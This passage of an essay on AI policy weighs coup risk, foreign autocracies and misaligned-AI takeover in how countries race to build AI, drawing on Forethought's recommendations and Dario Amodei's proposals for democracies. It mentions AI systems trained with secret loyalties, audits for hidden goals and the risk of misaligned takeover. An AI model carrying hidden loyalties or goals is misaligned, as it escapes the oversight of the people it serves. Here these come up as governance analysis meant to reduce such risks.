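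The way a country races to build advanced AI affects its risk of a coup. Forethought thinks coups are significantly more likely if only one project is developing the most advanced AI, and advises against merging projects unless this is necessary to reduce other risks. A government in a hurry might merge them anyway to pool chips and engineers. Suppose the merger makes typical foreign autocracies 5 percentage points less likely, which is worth accepting 3.5 points of misalignment risk. If it also makes the worst kind of regime 0.3 points more likely at home, the misalignment risk worth accepting falls by 3.3 points, to 0.2.

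### Measures aimed at the worst regimes

At a rate of 11, a measure that makes the worst regimes 0.1 percentage points less likely is worth as much as one that makes typical regimes 1.6 percentage points less likely. So it makes sense to look for policies that directly target the worst cases, particularly if they add little misalignment risk.

Forethought's recommendations against coups are of this kind. Developers would train AI to obey the law and to refuse to help stage coups or hide loyalties in other systems. They would also check models, training data and training code for secret loyalties, and adopt security strong enough to stop their own senior executives from accessing models that lack safeguards. Auditors who learned to find hidden loyalties might get better at finding hidden goals that nobody intended, so this work could reduce both risks. But training an AI to refuse orders could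 be dangerous if its values were wrong.

Other measures limit how much AI any one person controls. Forethought recommends that governments buy military AI from several suppliers and that no single person direct enough of it to stage a coup. Companies would share their most capable systems with several independent groups so that a few executives do not have exclusive access. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI* reports that Amodei wants an absolute ban on using AI for domestic mass surveillance and propaganda, and that his main worry about autonomous weapons is too few "fingers on the button." He also wants democracies to use AI to "disrupt and degrade autocracies from the inside." This might bring down a bad regime, but could also convince a mild one that it must become harsher to survive.

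Forethought concedes that a determined leader could remove many of these safeguards on the way to taking power. It thinks some, such as government oversight and terms of use built into the technology, would be harder to remove because no one person could do so. It also argues that powerful people have a reason to support the safeguards now, while none of them knows who would come out on top. Its analysis mainly covers safeguards in democracies, which would offer much less protection against a foreign ruler who already commands his army. But if much of the danger comes from a seizure of power in the country with the best AI, safeguards matter most there.

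Democracies could also bargain with milder regimes. *Amodei's AI Plan To Democratize China* (Corr, 2025) describes a strategy in which democracies use their lead to offer autocracies a share of AI's benefits if they agree not to attack. AI would then help people in those countries get around censorship until they brought about democracy themselves. But a ruling party has little reason to accept a deal that it expects to end its rule. It would give up much less in a narrower bargain, in which both sides slow down and let inspectors check that they have. Amodei's plan ends with such coordination, though he expects verification to be difficult, and Anthropic thinks democracies must be well ahead to get good terms.

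Whether an agreement to slow down is worthwhile depends on the other side's regime. Suppose it makes a misaligned takeover 3 percentage points less likely but the other side's victory 2 points more likely. On a scale where a misaligned takeover is worth 0 and a good outcome 100, a mild regime might be worth +50. The 2 extra points are then only as bad as 1 point of misalignment risk, for a net gain of 2. With one of the worst regimes, they are as bad as 22 points, for a net loss of 19. The agreement breaks even with a regime worth −50, so it would be worth making with most autocracies, including some fairly nasty ones.

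A mild regime could still turn cruel after signing a deal. The other side could then stop honouring an agreement to slow down, but it could not take back chips or model weights it had already handed over. Medicines and cheap electricity would be safer to offer.
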